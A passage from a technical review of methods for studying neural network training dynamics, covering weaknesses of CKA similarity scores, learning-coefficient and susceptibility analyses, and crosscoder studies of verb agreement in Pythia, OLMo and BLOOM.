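| Random seed and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Random seed and number of deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Model's accuracy on a set of unusual sentence pairs | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model's accuracy on pairs involving antonyms | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
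| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Model's accuracy on pairs involving numbers | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when the representations came from different layers and worst when small components were missing. The Procrustes distance was the best measure or close to it in each of the first three comparisons. In the last two, no measure predicted performance well. These tests used fully trained models, so they do not show which measure would best track one model through training.

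The ranking also depends on the kind of damage. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a test in which researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers. In that test, CKA and the Procrustes distance tracked changes in the networks' behaviour better than CCA measures did. The survey also notes that little work has examined how similarity scores relate to behaviour.

### Changing CKA while the network works as before

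CKA can also fall sharply when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens when some of the inputs' activations all move the same distance in one direction. As that distance grows, CKA between the original and altered representations approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

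where $\rho$ is the share of inputs in the group that moves, $m$ is the group's mean activation before the move, $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of all activations and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions.

Moving the activation for just one input can bring the similarity score close to zero. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, if that activation starts at a typical distance from the centre, the score approaches about 0.001 as it moves farther out, even though the other 9,999 activations have not moved relative to one another.

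Davari and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They trained a linear classifier on the last layer before the output, then moved that layer's representations of a group of images in a direction that did not cross any of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and moved representations fell rapidly towards 0, while the same linear classifier still labelled over 90% of the images correctly in both. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered CKA, but only over a much larger distance.

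They then retrained the network to produce particular CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike, or all look different, with hardly any loss of accuracy:

| Aim of the retraining | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| Make the first and last layers similar | 85.4% |
| Make all layers similar | 85.5% |
| Make all layers dissimilar | 85.4% |

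They also trained networks whose maps of CKA scores resembled a Christmas tree and a sword. In the network whose layers all looked similar by CKA, training had moved a group of images from one class far from the rest, much as in the theorem, although they had not specified this method.

Ordinary training does not aim for a particular CKA score, so these experiments show what is possible rather than what usually happens. Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter some of the changes they studied. But they cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which a few dominant images caused high CKA between the later layers of large networks, without deliberate manipulation. A researcher who finds a sudden change in CKA can check whether a few inputs caused it by removing those with the largest activations and recomputing the score.

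### Why early and simple features dominate

In the two-unit example, the property the layer gained had a hundredth of the variance of the one it kept. Real networks may often develop similarly, because simple features tend to take up more variance than complex ones. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to output two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

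The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one more slowly, but reached perfect test accuracy on both. The easy feature still accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer. On a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. Adding a suitable vector to the activations could reverse the network's answer for either feature without affecting the other, so the network used both representations.

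The variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. A change in CKA during that period could therefore come mostly from the easy feature, even though the important new ability was computing the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature first, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. A hard feature can be built from its inputs in several ways, so they then counted the variance due to any combination of the four inputs behind it. The gap disappeared under this broader count in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but remained large in those that had learned both features together. Learning order and the variety of ways to represent a hard feature therefore both contribute to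 the gap.

How common a feature is also affects how much variance it takes up. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though accuracy was perfect on both. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier in a sequence tended to take up more variance than later ones.

The bias towards easier features has exceptions. Residual networks trained to classify the colour, texture and shape of objects represented shape most strongly, although colour was easiest to learn. When the small network was trained with Adam and moderate dropout, it represented the hard feature slightly more strongly at the end of training. *Representation biases* (Lampinen et al., 2025) reports that other researchers have found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

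Where the bias holds, the CKA between a layer during training and the same layer at the final checkpoint mainly shows when the layer's early, simple features settled. CKA can approach 1 while the layer is still learning complex features that account for little of the variance.

### Similar representations and different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* looked for a gap between similarity and performance in 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, plus two larger ones. The models answered 800 questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The study used CKA to compare the models' activations at the last token of each question.

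Among the 14 smaller models, mean CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four of them answered correctly and 0.830 on questions that at least ten answered correctly. Pairs of models also had higher CKA on questions where their answers differed (0.951) than on those where they agreed (0.906). High similarity was therefore a poor sign that two models would give the same answer.

The claim that models are more alike on hard questions has weaker support. CKA was higher on hard questions than on easy ones by 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and only 0.007 for everyday situations, but for mathematics it was 0.122 lower. These four gaps average about 0.02, much less than the overall gap of 0.067. Part of the overall gap may therefore arise because the hard and easy questions came from different mixes of subjects.

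The study also compared layers before and after the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Mean CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models can represent a question similarly and then process it differently, so a score from a single layer may poorly summarize how alike two models are.

In a further test, a probe for correctness trained on one model was right 66% of the time when applied to another. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the models represent correctness in the same way. Removing the directions most useful for this probe changed only 1.5% of answers on the five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly, and 5.5% on a larger set. The high CKA scores probably reflect other properties of the questions, because correctness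 is only one of the many targets in CKA's average.

### The case for averaging

An average over many targets is still a reasonable way to look for change when no one has singled out a property to track. Harvey and colleagues point out that a representation often serves many purposes. For example, edges and textures in an image help with recognising objects, separating them from the background and compressing the image. Ding and colleagues add that a small set of probes may miss differences between representations, and that models with similar probe accuracy often perform very differently on unfamiliar data.

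Giving more weight to high-variance directions can also be justified. Harvey and colleagues liken the probe's weights to the connections to a downstream neuron, where strong connections take a lot of resources to build and maintain. If the next layer also has difficulty using low-variance signals, it is reasonable for CKA to discount them. But Lampinen and colleagues found that networks sometimes use low-variance features.

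Researchers can also choose measures between a single probe and an average over all targets. If some targets matter more than others, the average inner product becomes

$$\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_zK_Y),\qquad K_z=\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}].$$

Setting $K_z=I$ gives the ordinary average, and using one fixed target compares two probes. Between these extremes, a researcher could include a set of grammatical properties, or favour targets that take similar values on similar inputs. The second option needs no labels, but the researcher must decide which inputs count as similar. Harvey and colleagues outline this approach and leave a full investigation to future work.

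Giving a property more weight may have little effect if the penalty still discounts it. In the example where the layer gains $b$, the average would have to weight $b$ about 30,000 times as heavily as $a$ and $c$ to bring the CKA-style score down to 0.5. With the CCA penalty, the score starts at 0.5, and weighting $b$ only 7 times as heavily brings it down to 0.25. Harvey and colleagues describe a family of measures whose penalties range gradually from CCA's to CKA's, so a researcher can check whether a conclusion depends on how much low-variance directions count.

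A researcher can also examine $K_Y-K_X$ directly instead of reducing it to one number. In the same example, the contributions of $a$ cancel, leaving $b$ as the pattern gained and $c$ as the pattern lost, even with CKA's penalty. The researcher could then look at which inputs have high and low values on each pattern to try to work out what the pattern represents. But if the variance of $a$ had also grown from 100 to 103, that growth would be the largest difference between the checkpoints.

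## Whether a change in the learning coefficient means that new structure has formed

A change in the LLC, like a change in a similarity score, can have several causes. Researchers who use the LLC to study training may rely on three claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before. The first is that the LLC changes when a network's structure changes, meaning which features it represents or which algorithm it uses. The second is the reverse, that a change in the LLC shows that the structure has changed. The third and most ambitious is that degeneracy helps to cause these structural changes.

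### Structural changes that move the LLC

The clearest evidence comes from a network so small that its exact LLC can be calculated. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Superposition means representing more features than there are units. The output is

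$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b),$$

where $W$ has two rows and six columns, $b$ holds six offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Only one input at a time is nonzero, with a value between 0 and 1.

Each column of $W$ corresponds to one input and can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. At many of the solutions where learning can pause, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The table gives the exact values for three of these solutions.

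| Solution | What the network does | Loss | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Represents five inputs and outputs 0 for the sixth | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon with a positive offset | Represents five inputs and always outputs 1/12, the sixth input's average value, for the sixth | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | Represents all six inputs | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

The LLCs come from counting the directions in parameter space that change the loss, each of which contributes 1/2. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, so the hexagon has 17 such directions and an LLC of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth input's arrow and offset can also vary without affecting the loss. That frees three more parameters, which leaves 14 directions and an LLC of 7.

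Chen and colleagues then trained such networks, starting near a four-cornered solution so that they would pass through several others. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated LLC rose at each step. The estimates were sometimes negative for very degenerate solutions, but they ranked the solutions correctly.

The evidence from larger networks is less direct. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on a version of the regression task described earlier, in which the hidden vectors came from a fixed set of $M$ vectors. A network can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard formula that works for any hidden vector. It can also memorise the $M$ vectors and identify which of them best fit the sequence. This second method is more accurate on the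 training task but fails on new vectors.

When $M$ was between 16 and 128, the networks' error on new vectors first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they switched to the memorised set. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of fully trained networks and found that it was higher for networks that had memorised more vectors. The LLC of these memorising networks overtook that of ridge regression at about the values of $M$ where the temporary ridge solution began to appear.

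This fits the idea that a network moves from a simple solution to a more complex and accurate one. However, Carroll and colleagues measured the LLC of ridge regression in networks that ended training at that solution, not in networks during the switch. A network that only passes close to the solution may differ from them.

### Structural changes that the LLC misses

The toy model also shows that two different structures can have the same LLC. If a network moved from the pentagon with a positive offset to the hexagon, it would start to represent another input, but its LLC would stay at 8.5. This example is hypothetical, because Chen and colleagues did not observe this transition in training. The same problem could arise in the regression transformers near the value of $M$ where the two algorithms' LLCs cross, because a switch between the algorithms would barely change the LLC.

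Another difficulty is that separate changes may overlap in time. An unreviewed course project trained a one-layer transformer on addition and multiplication modulo 113 together to see whether the LLC would show a separate stage for each operation. Networks trained on such tasks often memorise the training examples first and learn to solve new ones much later, a pattern known as grokking. The share of addition problems ranged from 30% to 70%, and the loss on new problems followed a separate schedule for each operation.

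The LLC did not fall in two stages. It rose quickly while the network memorised the examples, then fell only once, as the network learned to generalise. The fall started earlier when one operation dominated the training data, so the curve did respond to the timing of learning. The training loss had large spikes, and the estimates were sensitive to the sampler's settings, so a cleaner experiment might show more detail. Still, two gradual falls can easily add up to one if they overlap, and the whole-network LLC cannot separate them.

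The LLC rose when the toy network represented more inputs but fell when the arithmetic network replaced memorised answers with a general method, so a researcher cannot look only for rises.

### LLC changes without the expected transition

The reverse inference is that if the LLC changes, the structure must have changed. Hoogland and colleagues found an interpretable change in most of their stages, but not in the last stage of either model. Either the LLC can drift without any important change in the network, or the network changed in a way that their tests did not cover.

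A 2026 forum post reports a more direct test using a version of the toy model. The expected transition was a jump from about 1.8 to 2 in the number of dimensions that the weights effectively use. Only about 25% of 20 otherwise identical training runs with different random seeds showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. The LLC signal matched this jump rather than the emergence of the network's features, which had happened earlier, at around step 700.

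The experiment then used less sparse inputs, so that more of them were active at once. The network kept only two features, one for each hidden unit, and the jump did not occur. But the LLC still drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting, so a large drift doesn't show that this particular transition has happened.

This is a single unreviewed post about a tiny network. It does not show that the LLC moved without any structural change, because the network still had to learn its two features, which may account for some of the drift. The result is stronger evidence against inferring a specific event from the LLC alone and against relying on a single run.

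In the toy model, the size of a change in the LLC also doesn't distinguish representing a new input from guessing a constant. The exact LLC rises by 1.5 when the network moves from the plain pentagon to the hexagon, and by the same amount when it learns to output the sixth input's average. In both cases, three free parameters become fixed.

### The LLC of one component on one kind of data

One reply to these problems is that a single number for the whole network is too coarse. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measure what they call refined LLCs. They can vary the parameters of just one component, such as an attention head, while keeping the rest fixed. They can also replace the training data with another dataset, such as computer code.

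Write the network's parameters as $w^*=(u^*,v^*)$, where $v^*$ belongs to the chosen component $C$ and $u^*$ to the rest. If $L'_n$ is the loss on the chosen data, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda(w^*;C)=n\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}_v\,L'_n(u^*,v)-L'_n(u^*,v^*)\,\big].$$

The sampler works as before but moves only $v$. Choosing every parameter and the original training data gives back the ordinary LLC.

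Refined LLCs can add up to more than the LLC of the whole model, so they are not shares of it. For the loss $(w_1+w_2)^2$, the whole LLC is 1/2, because a change in one parameter can cancel a change in the other. If either parameter is frozen, changes in the other can no longer be cancelled, so each has a refined LLC of 1/2 and the two add up to 1.

Wang and colleagues tracked all 16 attention heads in the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. An automatic clustering method that used only the shapes of the curves produced groups that matched a separate classification of the heads by function. Besides previous-token and induction heads, that classification included current-token heads, which attend to the current token, and multigram heads, which mainly help to predict common sequences of tokens,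 sometimes with gaps between them.

In the second layer, heads that had memorised more sequences tended to have higher refined LLCs than heads with simpler functions, such as continuing a repeated pattern or closing a bracket. The researchers could not have clustered the heads confidently from their final LLCs alone, so they needed the LLC curves over the whole of training.

The two induction heads had nearly the same refined LLC at the end of training, but when measured on code, one head's value was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head would specialise more in patterns common in code. They then disabled each head and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. For the head with the higher value, these tokens more often involved punctuation and special characters, as predicted.

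Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to find a previously undescribed circuit. They measured the heads' refined LLCs on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only simple multigrams. From about the third stage of training, these LLCs began to fall relative to those on ordinary text. The drop was surprisingly large for the first-layer multigram heads, whose function did not appear to have changed. The researchers guessed that these heads had stopped handling some simple sequences and begun to supply information to the second-layer multigram heads.

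They tested this on a second-layer head that helps close brackets. When they removed only the information reaching it from the first-layer multigram heads, its predictions for nested brackets got worse. This dependence appeared at about the expected time. For brackets without nesting, the same intervention had little effect by the end of training. Measurements of the weights also showed that the two groups of heads became more closely connected during the fourth stage.

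These results make it more credible to infer structure from the LLC, mainly because Wang and colleagues used refined LLCs to form predictions and then tested those predictions by intervening on the network. The refined estimates have the same weaknesses as the ordinary LLC, and changing the data adds another, because a network trained on mixed text may not be near a minimum of the loss on code. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their values.

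### Susceptibilities

Refined LLCs still require someone to choose a data set. Susceptibilities take the method down to single tokens by measuring how strongly each component is involved in predicting each one. For a token $y$ after context $x$, the susceptibility of component $C$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\ \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

Here $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token and $L$ is the average loss over all tokens. The term $\phi_C$ is the rise in average loss caused by changing $C$ while everything else keeps its trained value. The covariance is over parameter settings near the trained ones, with lower-loss settings being more probable.

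The susceptibility is negative if the changes to a head that harm the network overall also make "cat" less likely after a particular context. In that case, the head probably promotes "cat" there. If those changes make "cat" more likely, the susceptibility is positive and the head probably suppresses it. Apart from a constant factor, the susceptibility also approximates how fast the head's refined LLC would change if "cat" became more common in that context.

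In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated susceptibilities for the same two-layer model. This gave 16 numbers for each token in its context, one per attention head. They then plotted the tokens at four checkpoints using UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and keeps neighbours together where possible.

Most of the variation lay along one direction, which accounted for 98.8% of it at step 900 and 95.2% at the end. Nearly all heads promoted the tokens at one end of this direction and suppressed those at the other. The second direction reflected the induction circuit. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, its share of the variance among repeated patterns rose from 2.3% to 6.4%, and the tokens in those patterns separated from the others on the map. Earlier measurements had shown most of the circuit's growth in the same period.

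The map also contained a structure no one had been looking for. By step 9,000, a group of spaces and line breaks, all of which followed other spacing characters, had split off from the other tokens. By the end of training, the group formed a fin-shaped extension in which tokens farther out generally had more spacing characters before them, in some cases hundreds. The model therefore seems to distinguish spaces partly by how many came before.

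The researchers had already labelled spacing tokens as one of eight categories, which helped them notice the group. But they had not labelled the number of preceding spaces, which a probe would have required them to do. The changes also took place during stages that Hoogland and colleagues had linked to other abilities, so the LLC curve for the whole model did not show them separately.

Nobody yet knows how the model tracks these spaces, or whether a few heads are mainly responsible. UMAP can distort distances, but the averages of the original susceptibilities also changed with the number of preceding spaces. The model's small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens, which probably made the structure more prominent. Four training runs gave broadly similar maps, but all used the same architecture and data. Susceptibilities may also be less informative in models with more than 3 million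 parameters.

### Whether degeneracy causes development

All of this evidence could hold even if degeneracy were only a by-product of learning. When a network begins to use a parameter, changing that parameter starts to affect the loss, and the LLC tends to rise. The rise would then be a consequence of the new structure.

The argument for a causal role comes from the free energy formula, which implies that a Bayesian learner moves from a simple solution to a more accurate one once it has enough data. Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every transition in ordinary training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Murfet, a co-author, explains in a forum comment that, with enough data, the only real requirement for such a Bayesian transition is that the LLC be higher after it than before. An increase in the estimated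 LLC is therefore evidence that the Bayesian transition exists.

But a Bayesian transition does not necessarily affect training. In the toy model, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner should switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. Sampling confirmed a switch between 600 and 700, yet Chen and colleagues never saw it in ordinary training. Similarly, every regression transformer should in theory eventually leave ridge regression for the more accurate memorised solution, but those trained on 362 or more hidden vectors never did. Carroll and colleagues could not determine whether these networks lacked capacity, needed more training or do not behave like Bayesian learners.

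Neither case contradicts the hypothesis, which covers only transitions that occur in training. But both show that a Bayesian preference for a solution is not enough to make gradient descent reach it. Falls in the LLC, as in the arithmetic project, are harder to explain. If a later solution is both simpler and at least as accurate, the main terms of the formula favour it from the start, so they don't explain the delay. Carroll and colleagues suggest that smaller terms, which the usual formula leaves out, may matter in such cases.

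### Changing the data to change the structure

A test of causation needs an intervention. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, change the training data in ways that should alter which structure forms. Suppose that $dh$ lists small changes to the weights of the training examples and $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in quantities such as the LLC. If the matrix $\chi$ holds the susceptibilities, then approximately

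$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh=\chi^{+}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

The first equation predicts the effect of a change in the data. The second uses the pseudoinverse $\chi^{+}$ to find the smallest change in the data that should produce a chosen effect.

They first applied this to the induction circuit in the two-layer language model. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form earlier and respond more strongly to repeated patterns. Models with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

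This is good evidence that susceptibilities identify the data responsible for a structure, but much weaker evidence that degeneracy is the cause. If training doesn't reward a network for predicting repeated text, the network is unlikely to learn to do so, whatever the shape of its loss. Removing these tokens also changed the susceptibilities for numbers and parts of words, so the intervention was not perfectly specific.

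In a simpler intervention, Wang and Murfet replaced each run of spaces in the training text with a single space and retrained the model. When they tested it on the original text, the spacing extension on the map had largely broken up. They also replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a new extension appeared, arranged by the number of preceding brackets. They designed both changes by hand from the earlier map, without calculating what to change. The results show that the maps respond to patterns in the training data, but again provide little evidence about the role of degeneracy.

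Their experiment with brackets comes closer to testing it. Transformers learned to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out all sequences that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were incorrectly nested, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. Testing it on the excluded sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a network that counts would accept them.

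Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will prefer the one with the lower LLC. To favour nesting, a researcher should add examples that raise the LLC of counting networks more than that of nesting networks. Under simplifying assumptions, the best change to each example's weight is proportional to the difference between its two susceptibilities:

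$$dh\propto\chi^{\text{count}}-\chi^{\text{nest}}.$$

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and found two informative types of sequence, both of which the nesting and counting rules reject. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and should make nesting more complex. "Almost equal" sequences have two too many opening or closing brackets, tend to close brackets before opening them, and should make counting more complex. The researchers added more of each type to the training data, estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the new data, and trained 100 new networks on each version.

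| Training data | LLC of nesting networks | LLC of counting networks | Mean accuracy of new networks on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Much higher | Hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Much lower | Slightly lower | 0.497 |

With more almost nested sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. The almost equal sequences also shifted the result in the intended direction, but they did so by lowering the LLC of nesting, when they were expected to raise the LLC of counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear approximation may fail for changes this large. In both cases, the difference between the two LLCs still indicated which rule became more common.

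Differences in final accuracy cannot explain these shifts, because either rule can fit the new data perfectly. The shifts are therefore the best available evidence that the LLC influences what a network learns. But changing the data alters the course of training as well as the LLCs of the possible solutions. For example, extra almost nested sequences may favor counting early in training, so that gradient descent finds that rule first and stays there. The LLC of nesting could rise at the same time without affecting which rule the network learns.

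Wang and Murfet take their results as further support for the hypothesis that ordinary training favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. A more decisive experiment would use many altered data sets and test whether the difference in LLC is a better predictor of the learned rule than how quickly each rule reduces the loss early in training. The most useful data sets would be ones where the two predictions disagree.

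## Using several methods on the same training run

A similarity score can show when a network changed but not what it learned, and a crosscoder can identify a feature without showing that the network depends on it. Researchers can address some of these limitations by using the result of one method to decide where to apply the next.

No published study appears to have used probes, similarity measures, LLC estimates and crosscoders together on one training run. Separate groups have applied each method to Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, but they used different layers, texts and checkpoints. The clearest example of a study designed to combine some of these methods is *Crosscoding Through Time*, in which Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut studied how language models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. They used accuracy and activation similarity to choose checkpoints, crosscoders to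 match features across them, and a new score to show when each feature mattered for the task.

### Choosing checkpoints from accuracy and similarity

Bayazit and colleagues studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion parameters. Each test item is the opening of a sentence, such as "The octopi", with one correct next token ("have") and one wrong one ("has").

They measured accuracy throughout training and compared the middle layer's activations between every pair of checkpoints. For each input, they took the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors, then averaged over inputs. This measure is simpler than CKA but responds to more kinds of change. For example, if the whole activation space rotates, cosine similarity falls even though the relations between inputs stay the same.

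In Pythia, accuracy rose from chance (about 50%) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Over the same period, the activations stopped resembling those of the nearly random early network. A smaller change at 1 billion tokens suggested that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals before harder cases, such as sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. These token counts are consistent with a rounded 2 million tokens per step, so the checkpoints correspond to steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000 (the end of training).

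They then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triples of these checkpoints. The fit was worst for the final checkpoint. In the crosscoder trained on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, replacing the layer's activations with the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.54 respectively. The features may therefore miss more of what the final model uses than of what the early model uses.

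### The relative indirect effect

A feature with a large decoder norm may have nothing to do with verb agreement. To find the features that matter for the task, Bayazit and colleagues estimate how much harm it would do to remove each one. For a sentence opening $x$, they define

$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\log p(\text{correct}\mid x),$$

which is low when the model strongly prefers the correct token. The indirect effect of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$ is the rise in $m$ when its activation $f_i$ becomes zero:

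$$\mathrm{IE}_i^{c}=m(x\mid f_i=0)-m(x).$$

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" a probability of 0.2 after "The students". Then $m=\ln(0.2/0.6)=-1.10$. If removing a feature changes these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.3, $m$ rises to $-0.51$ and the indirect effect is 0.59. A positive value means the feature was helping the model favor the correct verb.

Removing 16,384 features one at a time would take 16,384 runs of the model for every input. The researchers instead estimate all the effects together from the gradient of $m$, much as Ge and colleagues did, at ten points between zero and the features' normal activations. They average the estimates over the inputs and compute the relative indirect effect, the share of a feature's total effect that falls at each checkpoint:

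$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{c}=\frac{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^{c}\rvert}{\sum_{c'}\lvert \mathrm{IE}_i^{c'}\rvert}.$$

One Pythia feature responds to the word ending "-ans", as in "vans". Its shares at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its effect at 1 billion tokens was about three and a half times its effect at the end. The crosscoders for pairs of checkpoints give similar results. In the pair with 128 million and 1 billion tokens, an "-ans" feature had 92% of its effect at the later checkpoint. In the pair with 1 and 4 billion tokens, the matching feature had 37% of its effect at the later checkpoint, close to the 38% calculated from the triple, $0.33/(0.53+0.33)$. The results from separately trained dictionaries are therefore consistent, with the feature becoming important between 128 million and 1 billion tokens (steps 64 and 512) and then fading. The comparison relies on the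 researchers' descriptions to match features between dictionaries.

| What the Pythia feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
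| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The shares show only how an effect divides between checkpoints, not how large it is. Because the formula uses absolute values, the shares don't distinguish a feature that helps at one checkpoint and harms at another from one that helps at both. The paper also describes setting average effects below 0.1 to zero. If this is done before the shares are calculated, effects of 0.12 and 0.09 would become shares of 1 and 0, and a feature that had weakened slightly would seem to have vanished.

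### Checking the scores by removing features

To test the estimates for each of four agreement tasks, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten features with the largest effects, one at a time, and measured the actual change in $m$ at both checkpoints of a pair. They ranked the features by the ratio of the two changes and compared this ranking with the relative indirect effect and the relative decoder norm.

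| Score | Mean rank correlation with removal, Pythia | Mean rank correlation with removal, OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Relative indirect effect | 0.945 | 0.952 |
| Relative decoder norm | 0.787 | 0.843 |

The difference was largest between 128 million and 1 billion tokens in Pythia, where the decoder norm's correlation averaged 0.710 and was as low as 0.316 on one task. Between 4 and 33 billion tokens in OLMo, the decoder norm had a slightly higher correlation (0.941 against 0.915).

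These results show that the gradient estimates closely approximate the effects of actually removing features. They are weaker evidence that the relative indirect effect is a better guide to features in general, because the researchers chose the ten features by their estimated effects on the same task.

Removing a feature also uses the crosscoder's own decoder vectors, so it cannot correct errors in the dictionary. Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty, so a feature that is weak at an early checkpoint may have a decoder vector of zero there. Its estimated and measured effects are then both zero, even if the network already encodes the concept. The relative indirect effect is therefore still subject to the artefacts that Minder and colleagues found, although it avoids counting strong but irrelevant features.

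### Changes after accuracy levels off

Pythia's accuracy on agreement hardly changed between 4 billion tokens (step 2,000) and 286 billion, but its features changed. Most of the important features were the same at both checkpoints, but many others had nearly all their effect at only one. Features for particular words and word endings lost influence, while features for broader classes, such as prepositions, gained it. From the benchmark score alone, the model would have appeared to have finished learning agreement by step 2,000.

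OLMo showed a similar pattern over a much longer run. Its accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while its activations kept changing until about 3 trillion. Later features included one for plural nouns that describe people by their jobs or attributes. However, some simple features, such as line-break detectors, remained important to the end.

The crosscoder may cause some of this turnover. In OLMo, one feature for regular plural nouns has an effect only at 4 billion tokens, and another with almost the same description has an effect only at 33 billion. The model may have replaced one mechanism with another, or the crosscoder may have split one changing concept into two features, as Ge and colleagues found for features that respond to repeated text.

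BLOOM's features became more widely shared between languages. For example, it first relied on a feature for the English "that", then gained one for "who", "that" and their equivalents in several languages between 550 million and 6 billion tokens. For each of six languages, Bayazit and colleagues listed the ten features that mattered most for number agreement, then counted how many each pair of languages shared. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens but was much higher at 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at 55 and 341 billion tokens, so it did not reveal the increase.

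Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi shared concerned punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that agreement is more complex in these two languages. A Hindi verb, for instance, may agree with its object. BLOOM was also trained on much less Hindi than English, which could contribute. The analysis covered only one middle layer, so it could miss features that the languages share in other layers.

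The people who described the features did not see their relative indirect effects, so they were less likely to describe late features as more abstract just because they expected them to be. Their descriptions still involve judgement, and they could not interpret some of the most important features.

### Dates from different methods on Pythia

Bayazit and colleagues saw accuracy rise between steps 64 and 2,000. Using crosscoders, Ge and colleagues found a turning point within this window, near step 1,000 or about 2 billion tokens. Probes and LLC estimates provide further dates.

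The most thorough probe results come from *PolyPythias*, because van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues tested ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They probed for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical relations, sentiment and topic. Each probe read a learned mixture of all the layers. They measured its F1 score and a second version of Voita and Titov's description length, which adds the cost of describing the probe to the cost of the labels:

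$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\Big[-\sum_j\log p_\theta(y_j\mid x_j)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

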